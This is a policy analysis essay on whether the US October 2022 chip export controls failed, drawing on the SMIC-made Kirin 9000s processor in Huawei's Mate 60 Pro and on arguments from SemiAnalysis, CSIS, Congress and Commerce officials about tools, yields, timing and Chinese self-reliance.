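On 12 September 2023, Patel and colleagues made the most forceful case against the rule. They thought it "abundantly clear" that the controls were failing, and not only because SMIC had got past 14 nm. They called the restrictions on tools "effectively meaningless", because SMIC could still buy practically everything that TSMC and Intel had used to make chips of this class.

Patel and colleagues pointed out that most of the machines that deposit, etch, clean and measure films at 7 nm could plausibly be used for 28 nm production too, which the rule did not restrict. They alleged that SMIC was falsely telling suppliers it was buying machines for 28 nm, then installing them on its 7 nm lines. They added that some people at the suppliers might know this and ignore it. If they were right, SMIC was exploiting the end-use control's reliance on what customers tell their suppliers.

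SMIC didn't even need to lie to get lithography machines. ASML could still ship its NXT:1980i family of DUV machines to China and service them there. TSMC had used the original model to raise its 7 nm output above 100,000 wafers a month, according to Patel and colleagues. So a policy with a threshold at 16/14 nm still allowed the sale of machines that the world's leading foundry had used to make 7 nm chips.

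In ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, a conversation with Doug O'Laughlin of the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, Patel compared the controls to taking pieces out of a jigsaw puzzle. China can replace one missing piece, but replacing a hundred out of two hundred would take too much engineering, time and money. Patel thought Washington had removed only a few. He also did not consider the Entity List an obstacle, because SMIC could buy through shell companies and the government was handing out licences "like candy".

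The host asked whether toolmakers could fail to notice what their machines were doing. Patel imagined a customer asking a service engineer for help depositing 36 nm copper lines. He said that TSMC's 7 nm process used such lines and no 14 nm process did, so the engineer should realise what the factory was making. (TSMC's tightest wires are in fact 40 nm apart, but no 14 nm process reaches that either.) Patel left open whether the suppliers were complicit or ignorant.

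Patel and colleagues ended their article with a list of twenty things that the United States and its allies could restrict. It included:

- immersion DUV machines, and servicing for equipment already in China;
- machines for etching, deposition, polishing, measurement and ion implantation, together with their parts;
- masks, light-sensitive coatings, etching gases and the chemicals from which deposition tools build films;
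- chip-design software, joint ventures and investment in China.

They said they were not advocating any particular item, but also that "half measures will not work". The materials are the most drastic part of the list, because a factory can keep running a machine it already owns, at least for a while, but it uses up gas and coating with every wafer. Allen took a similar view in his paper for CSIS. He doubted that even a complete ban on American sales to SMIC would close its advanced fabs. He saw a clear path to closing them only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands acted simultaneously and without warning to restrict several categories of exports, especially raw materials, to all of China.

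The people who called the rule too weak still thought export controls could work. Patel and colleagues believed that Western governments could stop the Chinese chip industry "in its tracks" if they chose to.

Their case depends on the claims that SMIC kept receiving suitable foreign tools after October 2022, that its yield was already good, that it had enough machines to reach 30,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, and that it could go on to 5 nm by 2025 or 2026. The claim about tools matters most, because if SMIC made the Kirin 9000s on machines it owned before the rule, the phone is no evidence that end-use checks were failing. Allen noted that Patel and colleagues had not specifically disclosed their sources for the alleged deception, and his own industry sources contradicted one another about it.

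Patel and colleagues also overstated their conclusion. They wrote that the controls were "not limiting" China's manufacturing capabilities or capacity, a much stronger claim than saying the controls had failed to stop 7 nm production. After two years of controls, SemiAnalysis still described evasion by Chinese firms as rampant, but wrote that the restrictions "have slowed progress in China" and put the gap in advanced logic chips at about five years. This more moderate position seems right, and it is compatible with the complaint about loopholes.

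### The letter from Congress

House Republicans quickly suspected that SMIC had violated American sanctions. "It sure looks like it did", Michael McCaul, chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said at the US embassy in The Hague a week after the phone went on sale, according to Bloomberg's *China's Top Chipmaker Appears to Have Violated Sanctions, US Congressman Says* (2023).

On 14 September McCaul and nine other Republicans wrote to Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce who ran BIS. The signatories included the chairs of the Armed Services Committee, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the select committee on China. In the letter, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) published, they said they were "extremely troubled and perplexed" by the bureau's inability to write and enforce effective rules. They wanted a briefing within two weeks, and they demanded that the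 Commerce Department immediately:

1. create a sanctions power aimed at Chinese companies that flout US technology controls, and use it to impose full blocking sanctions on SMIC and Huawei;
2. bar imports of SMIC's chips, particularly those that pose a security risk;
3. put both companies and all their subsidiaries on the Entity List, with a foreign direct product rule attached;
4. refuse every licence for Huawei, its subsidiaries and its spin-offs, such as the phone maker Honor;
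5. refuse every licence for SMIC, including for work at older nodes than 14 nm;
6. revoke the licences that suppliers to either company already held;
7. pursue criminal charges against executives of both.

The fifth demand follows from an observation Patel and colleagues also made, that a machine can move from a 28 nm line to a 7 nm line. This makes a licensing policy that distinguishes between the two hard to enforce, and refusing SMIC everything is the simple remedy. It would also have ended American suppliers' legitimate sales to SMIC's older fabs, a loss the letter does not address.

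The members' legal argument was different from SemiAnalysis's. They reasoned that American technology is present throughout chip production, so a chip that SMIC makes for Huawei suggests a violation. The relevant prohibition is the foreign direct product rule of 2020, which had cut off Huawei's supply from TSMC. It restricts chips made for Huawei with American equipment, whatever their node and, as Allen pointed out, regardless of when the factory bought the equipment. He thought a violation seemed to have occurred. Estevez was less definite when McCaul questioned him at a later hearing, saying that SMIC had "potentially" broken the law, as Bloomberg reported.

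If SMIC did break the 2020 rule, the Mate 60 Pro shows that the United States had trouble enforcing a ban on a company outside its reach. That is a serious problem, but we can't tell from it whether BIS drew the October 2022 fab controls too narrowly. If SMIC had made the same chip for a customer not on the Entity List, the members' main legal argument would not have applied, but SMIC would still have had a 7 nm factory.

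The letter also blamed BIS for granting licences worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" to companies under Communist Party control. Allen cited a narrower Reuters count, in which the department approved $61 billion of licences for suppliers to Huawei and nearly $42 billion for suppliers to SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. Those approvals may help explain how SMIC equipped itself, but they came well before the October 2022 rule and so can't show that the rule let equipment through.

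McCaul and Mike Gallagher, who chaired the China committee, made clear that they wanted more from export controls. They wrote to Sullivan in October that controls were "not failing national security" and blamed the officials who write the policies and decide on licences for failing the controls. The letter appears in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Gallagher Urge White House to Rectify Commerce's Export Control Failures* (2023).

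### Working, by the standard of delay

The administration's defence began with Raimondo's testimony to the House Science Committee on 19 September 2023. The Republican Darrell Issa told her that China had "bushwhacked" her with the launch, and she admitted that she had been upset. According to the House transcript, she said the only good news, if there was any, was that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale".

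This was a careful statement, and weaker than many later summaries of it. She said that the department had no evidence, three weeks after the phone came out, that SMIC could produce at scale, not that SMIC was unable to. She also gave no number for "at scale". A few thousand wafers a month would be trivial for TSMC but enough for millions of phone processors a year.

Raimondo did not sound as if her policy was succeeding, either. On 11 December, two months after her "incredibly disturbing" remark to the Senate, she called the chip "deeply concerning" and promised the "strongest action possible", according to John Xie (2023), in *US Commerce Secretary Vows 'Strongest Action' on Huawei Chip Issue*.

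The next day Thea Kendler, her assistant secretary for export administration, made a more confident case to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee. Kendler had submitted written testimony, the *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2023), but her remarks about the chip reached the public through press reports. She said that its performance and yields might both fall short of the market for such a device, and that it performed worse than what Huawei had "years ago". She concluded that "our export controls are meaningful in slowing China's advanced technology acquisition", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US officials doubt China's SMIC foundry can produce enough 7nm chips*. She added that the department shared the lawmakers' concerns about Huawei, according to van Gerven's *Official*.

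Kendler's comparison is good evidence that the 2020 rule hurt Huawei, but very little evidence about the fab controls, which aimed at factories such as SMIC's. Huawei went backwards by a generation between 2020 and 2023, as hardly any other leading phone maker did, because the 2020 rule cut it off from TSMC. Over the same period SMIC moved forward, from 14 nm to 7 nm.

By April 2024 Raimondo was confident that the controls were working. She told CBS that the chip's inferiority to American ones proved it, and that "we've out-innovated China". Hawkins and Diaz (2024), however, point out in *Huawei's 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is 'years behind what we have'* that 7 nm was generations ahead of where Washington had hoped to halt China.

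Her comparison also depends on what counts as American. The best chips that American companies designed in 2023 were well ahead of Huawei's, but TSMC made most of them in Taiwan. The controls were aimed at factories, and a comparison of factories is less favourable to the United States. Patel had pointed out in the conversation with ChinaTalk that SMIC's process was in the same class as the best one in products then on sale from Intel, the leading American manufacturer of logic chips. Intel expected to ship its next generation later that year.

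Schleich and Reinsch of CSIS offered a fuller defence than either official. They accepted that the chip was real but expected production to be unprofitable and unsustainable. They thought the yield could be as low as 15 per cent, and that SMIC might have to use a DUV machine three or four times to reach 7 nm, which would raise its energy and maintenance costs. They expected that phones with the chip might make up only a small fraction of Huawei's sales. They also thought the lack of EUV "puts a hard stop" on progress beyond 7 nm.

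This is the most useful version of the case because its predictions can turn out wrong. But it overstates the effect of the October 2022 rule. The Dutch had already blocked EUV machines, so SMIC would have suffered from the lack of them even without the rule.

### Preventing and delaying

Kendler's word "slowing" implies a different standard of success from the one most critics were using. A single 7 nm processor on sale shows that the controls did not prevent China from making chips more advanced than 14 nm, but it is poor evidence on whether they delayed China or raised its costs.

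Patel and colleagues shifted from one standard to the other. They first wrote that the government aimed to "limit" Chinese manufacturing, the word used in the rule, and later that it aimed to "stop further development", a phrase not in the rule. Officials had encouraged the confusion. In July 2023, a month before the launch, Kendler told lawmakers that "absolutely no advanced technology is permitted" to Huawei under the regulations, as Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported. Strictly speaking, she was describing what suppliers were allowed to sell, and Huawei could obtain advanced chips from SMIC without any change in that policy. But a listener could reasonably have understood her to mean that Huawei would not have advanced chips.

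Delay is a reasonable aim, because Sullivan had asked for as large a lead as possible and a lead is measured in time. Cost matters too, because a factory pays to process a whole wafer whether or not the chips on it work. If half of them fail, each good chip costs twice as much as it would if they all worked. This would be a minor problem for a company selling expensive phones to patriotic customers. It could be much worse for AI chips, because they are far larger and so more likely to contain a defect, and a developer needs thousands of them.

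Delay is a difficult standard to apply because nobody can observe it directly. Most of SMIC's five-year lag behind TSMC existed before the 2022 controls. To credit the controls with any of the gap, one must show that SMIC would have moved faster without them, for instance because it was waiting for machines or could not get broken ones repaired.

The standard also risks becoming impossible to fail. China has been behind in advanced chips for decades. If any Chinese chip worse than the newest American design proves that the controls are working, they will pass even in years when China is catching up. The rule set no target for delay or output, so Raimondo could treat the same chip as disturbing in October and reassuring in April.

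### Too early to judge

Allen's argument about timing begins with SMIC's work on N+2, which had been under way since at least early 2020, so much of it was done before the rule came out. Much of the equipment was probably in place too, since industry sources told Allen that a factory moving on from 14 nm can sometimes reuse more than 90 per cent of its machines. He says that in 2021 SMIC's main obstacle to making more complex 7 nm chips was a lack of skill in running the tools it already had. Export controls cannot remove machines that have already been delivered, and they can do little to stop engineers from gaining experience with them.

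SMIC had also been buying equipment rapidly both before and after it was added to the Entity List in December 2020, and Allen suspected that it had a large stock of spare parts. If he was right, ten months was a short time for a lack of new parts to slow its production.

The administration wanted Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking equipment alongside the United States, but their controls had not had time to affect the Kirin 9000s when Huawei released the phone. Japan's took effect in late July 2023, about five weeks before the release. A wafer spends months in the factory, so the chips in the first phones were already in production. The Dutch controls took effect in September, after the launch, and Dutch companies could complete deliveries under existing licences until the end of the year. Until these controls began, SMIC was largely free to buy from Japan and the Netherlands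 whatever it could not get from the United States.

An event is a good test of a policy if it is much more likely when the policy is failing than when it is working. Once SMIC had the tools and the simpler N+1 chip, an improved version in 2023 was likely if the rule was failing and fairly likely if it was working. Before the rule was issued, Jones had already forecast a tighter SMIC process for 2023. According to Allen, reports of a Huawei phone with a 7 nm SMIC chip were common enough by July 2023 for Chinese executives to comment on them in public. Van Gerven wrote in *US finds no evidence that China can manufacture 7nm at scale* that the chip shouldn't come as a surprise, since DUV could reach 7 nm and China had only recently lost access to some of the equipment.

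Allen thought the clearest test of what the United States could do alone was the memory maker YMTC. In December 2022 the US government imposed a near-total ban on American sales to YMTC, much stricter than its treatment of SMIC, and YMTC had to abandon plans for a 232-layer memory chip. But by the autumn of 2023 press reports suggested that it was confident enough to restart advanced production, with the help of subsidies, Dutch and Japanese machines, older American machines and improving Chinese ones. The case suggests that a strict ban can do damage quickly, but that the damage may not last if other countries keep selling machines.

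Allen still concluded that the end-use restrictions on equipment, one of the rule's main mechanisms, were "not working as intended" and needed an update to close loopholes. SMIC may have been able to make the chip because of tools and experience from before October 2022, and gaps in the end-use control may have let it keep supplying and expanding its factory afterwards.

Allen is more confident in his conclusion about the end-use control than his evidence warrants. In the same paper, he describes the accusations of diversion as unproven, and he has asked whether SMIC might simply have been exploiting legal loopholes and the allies' delay in joining the controls. The best defence of his conclusion is that the control could fail without anyone breaking the law. If a supplier can honestly believe that a machine is going to a 28 nm line, and has no good way to check, the control is weak whether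 or not SMIC is lying.

Allen also found the policy disappointing but did not dismiss it. He quoted with some sympathy the Bloomberg columnist Tim Culpan, who called the curbs "porous, not useless". Allen thought the controls had probably limited China's access to anything finer than 7 nm at a competitive cost, and to anything finer than 5 nm at all.

The argument from timing was strong in September 2023, but it would be a poor excuse for a similar surprise three years later, once the allied controls had been in force long enough to wear down SMIC's stocks. It also implies that somebody chose to bring the rule in too late to affect the chip, after years in which SMIC could see it coming. Allen himself pressed this complaint harder over time. In April 2025 he told a House subcommittee that the government had signalled new limits on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, five months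 before imposing them, which gave Huawei time to build up a "multi-year stockpile". He said Washington makes that choice "again and again and again", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025).

### What each reading predicts

The phone alone could not settle the argument, but the three readings lead to different expectations about SMIC, which the table sets out as they stood in 2023. Some are forecasts that Patel, Allen, Schleich or their co-authors made, and the rest follow from their arguments. Allen was nearly as optimistic about SMIC's output as Patel and colleagues, so high output would count against the administration's reading without deciding between the other two.

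| | The rule was too weak | The controls were working | The chip came too early to test the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | SMIC goes on buying foreign tools fit for 7 nm after October 2022 | SMIC runs short of machines, parts or servicing | SMIC relies mainly on tools from before the rule, and supplies tighten once the allies act |
| Yield | Already good in 2023 | Low for years, which makes each working chip expensive | About half in 2023 and improving with practice, but perhaps never as high as TSMC's |
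| Volume | At least 30,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by about 2025 | Too few chips for Huawei's needs | Capacity of about 35,000 wafers a month at 7 nm before long |
| Later nodes | A true 5 nm chip in 2025 or 2026 | Nothing finer than 7 nm, or only very late and at a loss | 5 nm possible without EUV, but at an uncompetitive cost |

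## The view that the controls speeded up China's self-reliance

All three readings assume that tighter controls would have held China back further, but some critics doubt this. They think the controls helped to produce the Kirin 9000s, because a Chinese company that can no longer buy abroad has to buy at home. In their view, the United States gave SMIC a rich customer and Chinese toolmakers a protected market, then alarmed Beijing into subsidising them. If they are right, closing the loopholes could speed up China's self-reliance.

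The worry that the controls would backfire predates them. On 16 September 2022, the day Sullivan called for as large a lead as possible, ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) warned that curbs on older chipmaking equipment would hurt American firms and might do little damage to Chinese innovation. It mostly predicted that the controls would be useless. The argument that they actively helped China gained force after the Mate 60 Pro appeared.

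Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, has argued this view in the most detail. In *China's Semiconductor Industry Advances despite U.S. Export Controls* (2024), published by CSIS, with which he was then affiliated, he called the phone the "unsurprising result of adept adjustments" by Chinese companies after October 2022. In *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an American Affairs essay, he wrote that American controls, particularly the October 2022 rule, had "added rocket fuel" to Chinese toolmakers' efforts to get into leading fabs. Triolo says he wrote the 2024 assessment from the viewpoint of the global chip industry, which loses sales under the controls. His account is well informed, but outsiders can't check much of it because he withheld details of his sourcing on a subject that had become sensitive in China.

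The mechanism he describes is plausible. A new chipmaking tool improves when a fab runs real wafers through it and tells the maker what went wrong. As long as Chinese fabs could buy the best American machines, they had little reason to risk wafers on a worse Chinese one, so Chinese toolmakers got little of this feedback. Similarly, Huawei had little reason to pay SMIC for inferior chips until it lost access to TSMC in 2020.

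### More self-reliant, or further ahead?

The modest version of this argument is that the controls added urgency and money to an existing drive for self-reliance. The strong version is that China's chip industry is further ahead than it would have been without the controls. The modest version can easily be true even if the strong one is false, because an industry can become more self-reliant and less capable at the same time. For example, a fab that replaces a good American etching machine with a mediocre Chinese one raises its share of domestic tools but probably lowers its yield.

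*Backfire* (2025), a report by ITIF, a Washington think tank that studies innovation policy, comes close to the strong claim when it says that Huawei is more innovative than it was before the US government tried to cut off its supplies. But most technology companies improve over six years, so the relevant comparison is with a Huawei that could still use TSMC. With that access, Huawei would almost certainly have avoided falling back from 5 nm to 7 nm in its phone processors. The strong claim is more plausible for SMIC, which gained the work that TSMC lost.

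Broad market-share figures don't help much either. *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026) cites a European Commission study in which China's share of the global semiconductor industry rose by 18 per cent between 2017 and 2023. Nearly all of that period came before the October 2022 rule, and the figure covers the whole industry, including the older kinds of chip that the fab controls didn't restrict.

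Beijing's complaints about the controls count against the strong claim. *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls*, another of Triolo's American Affairs essays, reports that Xi Jinping complained to Biden in April 2024 that the restrictions were meant to "suppress China's trade and technology development". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had said a month earlier that they had reached a "bewildering level of unfathomable absurdity". Leaders do not usually protest so strongly against a policy they think helps them. They might still object to one that would eventually strengthen their industry if it did enough harm in the meantime, and Triolo thinks China's leaders saw the controls as a serious short-term threat to growth. He also reports that China's chip companies would all have preferred to remain part of the global industry.

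Chinese official commentary has given differing accounts of how the controls affected China's progress. In 2023 state media declared that "extreme suppression by the US has failed", as Allen's paper for CSIS records. In the state-run China Daily, Ma (2026), in *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency*, wrote that the controls were catalysing China's drive, and cited significant progress in making photoresist, the light-sensitive coating. A month earlier the same newspaper had published Zhu (2026), *Tech crucial factor shaping China-US ties*, under a headline about Chinese innovation "despite Washington curbs". Ma presented the controls as a cause of China's progress, whereas the earlier headline presented them as an obstacle to it. Both accounts make US policy look misguided, which is presumably why the newspaper published both.

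### A policy that began before the rule

The obvious objection to this view is that China had been trying to make its own chips for years before the 2022 controls. According to CSIS, the government set up its main chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in semiconductors a leading goal of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Allen says chip self-sufficiency went from an industrial priority to a national security priority in 2018, when the United States restricted sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company.

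Chinese institutions were working to reduce their dependence on foreign technology well before October 2022. In April 2019 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a state research funder, invited proposals for an emergency study of "chokepoint" technologies, meaning foreign technologies that China depended on and could be cut off from. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, notes that the call came less than a month before Washington put Huawei on the Entity List. The memory maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain years before Washington banned sales to it. By May 2021 it had reportedly had more than 800 people working on this full time for two years. Industry sources told Allen that YMTC had also identified the foreign firms that supplied parts to the American toolmakers and had tried to buy from those firms directly.

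These dates defend the October 2022 rule well but do little for American policy as a whole, because the ZTE and Huawei cases were American controls too and created much of the urgency. The modest claim therefore holds up well if "the controls" means everything since 2018. If it means only the October 2022 rule, the rule can have caused much less of the push for self-reliance, and very little of what it caused can have affected a chip on sale eleven months later.

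The rule did threaten more companies than earlier measures, which had mostly hit named firms. Before it, a Chinese fab with no ties to Huawei or the army could hope to avoid US controls. After October 2022, any fab in China could lose its suppliers by moving to a finer process. Triolo found that Beijing and Chinese companies also feared further controls on older chips, and he expected them to prefer production lines free of Western tools and materials even for those chips. An analysis carried by The Republic of Agora (2024) similarly concluded that China was now on a path toward removing American technology altogether. Such fear can spread faster than the controls, because companies can worry about being targeted next before any rule applies to them.

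### State money and Huawei's leading role

The size of the Big Fund, the chip fund set up in 2014, is one way to compare China's effort before and after the rule. According to Manoj Harjani, in a 2024 commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the first phase raised 138.7 billion yuan and the second, in 2019, raised 200 billion. He reported a target of 300 billion for the third phase, announced in September 2023, and *Innovation under Pressure* gives its eventual size as 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. The second phase was 44 per cent larger than the first, and the third was 72 per cent larger than the second. The fund was already growing before the rule and grew faster afterwards, which fits the modest claim, but three phases are few data points and the second came after the ZTE case.

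The third phase can't have paid for the Kirin 9000s, because the government announced it after the phone was on sale. Triolo writes that the fund has paid out its money slowly because earlier corruption scandals made officials cautious. A separate National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, launched late in 2025, may eventually mobilise up to 1 trillion yuan (about $144 billion) over fifteen to twenty years, but it covers other "hard tech" fields as well as chips.

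Huawei's new role is more clearly a response to American pressure. In March 2023 the government reportedly put Huawei, SMIC and the toolmakers AMEC and Naura at the centre of a new self-reliance programme, with Huawei effectively in charge. Huawei had already begun preparing after it lost access to TSMC in August 2020. It set up a company called Huawei Precision Manufacturing, invested in fabs and their suppliers, and recruited teams of equipment engineers, according to *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls*. One observer told Triolo that China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had given Huawei "a blank check". By 2026 he put Huawei's network at about two thousand companies across the chip supply chain, with about thirty organisations working on advanced lithography.

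This network probably would not have formed without the American measures, because before 2019 other Chinese firms had little reason to let Huawei organise them. It is less clear whether the network makes China's chip industry better overall. Triolo describes rival firms as wary of Huawei's growing dominance, and the industry ministry, which oversees the Big Fund, thinks Huawei has too much influence. Huawei has recruited aggressively for its own fabs in Shenzhen, at times harming established companies, while SMIC has been under pressure to stretch its foreign machines to make Huawei's most advanced designs. Harjani suspects that zealous state direction may prove the industry's biggest obstacle, since innovation is "seldom manufactured or bought". A national champion can get reluctant suppliers to cooperate, but it can also leave firms with better ideas short of engineers.

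### What happened to Chinese toolmakers

Chinese tools played little part in making the Kirin 9000s. Industry experts told Allen in 2023 that China's equipment companies together could produce less than 10 per cent of the types of advanced machine that a 7 nm fab needs. The chip is therefore weak evidence for the argument's claims about toolmakers, though it fits the claims about Huawei and SMIC much better.

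Chinese toolmakers were growing quickly both before and after October 2022. Naura, the largest, increased its revenue by about 60 per cent in 2021, by about half in both 2022 and 2023, and by about 35 per cent in 2024, so its growth did not jump after the rule. Perhaps growth would have slowed sooner without the rule, since 50 per cent is harder to achieve from a larger base. But Chinese chipmakers were also building many new fabs in these years, which raised demand for every toolmaker's products, including those of foreign firms.

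Triolo's case rests more on what happened inside the fabs. He predicts that by 2028 every new fab in China will probably be able to run with half its tools made domestically, even without state support, which he says would have been inconceivable in 2022. He thinks the toolmakers learn by supplying makers of memory chips, which are somewhat easier to make than logic chips. YMTC lost its American suppliers in 2022, and CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM, lost them in January 2025. Both had to give Chinese machines a serious trial, and Triolo expects the toolmakers to apply what they learn to logic fabs like SMIC's. This is the best evidence for the modest claim, because the controls forced these fabs to change suppliers. The 50 per cent figure is still a forecast, and if the other half of the tools includes lithography, more than half the difficulty will remain.

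By the summer of 2024 American toolmakers were also protesting that the controls damaged them and gave Chinese innovation a massive boost, and several members of Congress wrote of a "death spiral" for some of them. The toolmakers had an obvious interest in saying so, but lost sales do reduce what a company can spend on research. The Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* describes the same danger as "designing out", in which a customer deliberately removes a restricted technology from its products. Its example is the Mate 60 Pro, in which Huawei replaced Qualcomm's chips, and it puts Qualcomm's lost sales at 60 million chipsets in 2024. That number seems to be an upper limit, because it equals the total number of phones that analysts close to Huawei's supply chain expected the company to sell that year.

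The strong claim, like the administration's claim of delay, depends on how China would have developed without the controls, which nobody can observe. For comparison, CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* looks at solar panels and electric cars, two industries where the United States did not restrict exports in this way. China came to lead in both. Tesla brought its methods to China and greatly improved the local supply chain, which now also supplies its competitors. Most of Tesla's early Chinese employees reportedly work for rival Chinese firms. Elon Musk said in January 2024 that without trade barriers Chinese carmakers would "pretty much demolish" most others. Open access can therefore also strengthen a competitor. The CSIS paper does not claim that controls would have prevented China's rise in either industry.

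Triolo replies to this comparison that chips differ from other sectors because the tools are so complex and the supply chains so international that newcomers find it unusually hard to break in, and that cutting-edge Chinese fabs had good reason to keep buying foreign machines. He seems right about the fabs, but his point explains why Chinese tools would have spread more slowly without the controls. It doesn't show that Chinese chips would have been worse, and with free access to American machines and perhaps EUV they would probably have been better. A control can set a fab back in the short term and still create a competitor for its American supplier ten years later. The most plausible position is close to that of Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, who holds that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American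 lead.

### The count of stock-market listings

One widely shared piece of evidence is a 2026 analysis by Morgan Stanley, an American investment bank, which TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* took from a South China Morning Post report. The bank looked at 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market, a stock exchange for technology firms, between 2022 and 2026. The share working on technologies for which China depends on foreign suppliers rose from less than a tenth in 2022 to about a fifth in 2026, or 21 companies, 19 of them closely tied to the chip supply chain. On a looser definition, which counted companies that contributed to self-sufficiency in supply chains, the share rose from 41 to about 60 per cent.

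The reported numbers are hard to reconcile. If 21 companies were a fifth of the listings in 2026, there were about 100 listings that year, close to half the total for the whole period. Either 2026 had unusually many listings or someone has mixed up two different counts.

More importantly, the method records which companies sold shares but does not test why they did. Beijing was promoting these listings. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI, chip firms are driving an onshore IPO rebound* (2026) reported in June that the government was trying to bolster them and that technology listings in mainland China were heading for their best year since 2023. Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (2026) quoted an industry analyst who credited policies that favour "hard-tech" companies on the Star Market. Applications then fell. Yicai Global's *China's IPO Market Cools in Second Half Amid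 Tighter Scrutiny* counted 242 new applications on the mainland exchanges in the first half of 2026 and only six between July and early November. The exchanges also terminated reviews, particularly those of chip companies. American controls did not tighten and loosen in step with these changes. The count is consistent with the modest claim, but TechRadar's headline, that controls "actually helped", goes well beyond it.

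### Chinese lithography machines

A protected market has helped China least in lithography. According to *Innovation under Pressure*, Chinese companies now make etching, deposition, cleaning and measuring tools that work well with multipatterning, but in early 2026 SMIC still relied on ASML's DUV machines to print its 7 nm chips.

In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. That December Reuters described a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen which could generate the right light but had not yet made a working chip. Triolo distrusts the Reuters report. Even if it is accurate, a prototype is far from a production machine, which has to run day and night and place each pattern within about 2 nm of the previous one. A poor scanner also does more damage in a fab than a poor etching tool, because it spoils every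 layer it patterns, whereas the fab can test the etching tool on one step and keep the rest of its line running.

Harjani thinks the controls have worked better for lithography than for other equipment because so few companies make the machines. This suggests a limit to the backfire argument, since a ban helps a local supplier most when the supplier is already good enough for a customer to use and learn from, as Naura was in etching and deposition. If the local product barely exists, the ban mostly just deprives the customer of equipment. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, is aiming for about 70 per cent self-sufficiency by 2028, which Triolo considers attainable in some areas but not all. Lithography could well fall in the remaining 30 per cent.

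### Chip-design software

Huawei needed software as well as a factory. Designers use electronic design automation (EDA) programs to lay out billions of transistors and check that the design will work, and in 2023 the only companies with mature programs for 7 nm were American. Huawei had legally used these programs for its first 7 nm chip. Since 2020 US rules have barred the suppliers from renewing its licences or sending it updates.

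In March 2023 Huawei announced that it had developed its own tools for designing 14 nm chips. Allen did not believe that it could also have finished 7 nm tools in time to design the processor for a phone that went on sale in August, since both the tools and the chip take years to develop. Industry officials told him that Huawei had most likely used pirated American software. They reached this view by elimination, because a finished chip doesn't show whether the software used to design it was licensed. Piracy remains the most likely explanation, and late in 2024 Triolo still described HiSilicon as working with American tools.

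Piracy weakens the backfire argument. A designer with a working pirated copy of the best American program has less need of a Chinese one, so Chinese software firms gain less from the ban than Chinese toolmakers, whose etching machines and other equipment can't be replaced by pirated copies. Triolo says HiSilicon is nonetheless getting better at working without American software. He also expects it to move more of its designs from the architecture it licenses from Arm to RISC-V, an open standard that anyone may use.

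In late May 2025 the Commerce Department extended the software restrictions to all of China by requiring licences for sales of chip-design (EDA) software, then withdrew the requirement in early July as part of a trade truce. Those five or six weeks were enough to persuade Chinese designers with no connection to Huawei that they should have a domestic alternative ready, though too few to stop a chip design that takes years. A brief restriction therefore denies China almost nothing but still creates most of the incentive to replace American software.

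## Whether the rule reached the tools that made the chip

The October 2022 rule restricted the supply of tools, so the value of the Kirin 9000s as a test of the rule depends on when SMIC got the tools used to make it. Nobody outside SMIC has published a list of its machines with delivery dates, and a teardown can't show when they arrived. But the history of SMIC's factories and its suppliers' licences suggests that most of the equipment was in place before the rule came out. SMIC had bought it under restrictions from 2020 that sounded strict but blocked very little equipment.

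### SMIC's 7 nm line before October 2022

SMIC announced SN1 and SN2, two fabs on the same Shanghai campus, in 2017, according to Allen's paper for CSIS. That was two years before Huawei went on the Entity List and five years before the rule. SN1 makes 14 nm chips, which SMIC began selling in 2019. SMIC develops its most advanced processes at SN2, where it later made both N+1 and N+2 chips. SMIC's engineers were working on N+2 by early 2020.

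The first SMIC 7 nm chip that outsiders identified came from a Bitcoin mining machine called the MinerVa7. TechInsights found it in July 2022, and Allen thinks SMIC may have been selling such chips since July 2021. When people soon asked Abt whether the chip showed that American sanctions weren't working, he replied that this kind of research takes years and that SMIC had been developing 7 nm technology for a long time. So people were already having much the same argument about sanctions three months before the October 2022 rule.

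The mining chip got far less attention than the phone, and it was weaker evidence of what SMIC could do. Bitcoin mining repeats one short calculation over and over, so a mining chip is mostly many copies of one small circuit, and if a few copies fail, the owner loses only a little speed. A phone processor has many different parts, and a fault in one can make the whole chip useless. The mining chip also lacked dense SRAM. TechInsights added that SMIC made it in small quantities and that N+1 had been having yield problems. A company that needs a few thousand chips can pick out the good ones, but Huawei needed millions of processors that all behaved alike.

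The mining chip is nearly as good evidence about tools as the phone, though. N+1 and N+2 have similar dimensions and need the same kinds of machine for lithography, deposition and etching. SMIC therefore had a working set of 7 nm tools by the middle of 2022 at the latest, but it may have had too few of them.

### Machines that serve several nodes

A restriction that begins at a particular node is less effective because most machines can be used for more than one node. An etching machine, for example, can etch wide or narrow lines. A finer node requires tighter control and more passes through the machine, but often not a different model.

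The industry calls keeping machines from one node to the next "capex recycling" because it spreads capital spending over several generations of chips. The reuse rate of more than 90 per cent that anonymous industry sources gave Allen is the top of a range. But it fits what Patel and colleagues wrote in 2023 about the overlap between 7 nm and 28 nm, as well as SMIC's own history. Allen wrote in the CSIS paper that SMIC, with a 14 nm line in 2019, already had nearly everything it needed for 7 nm.

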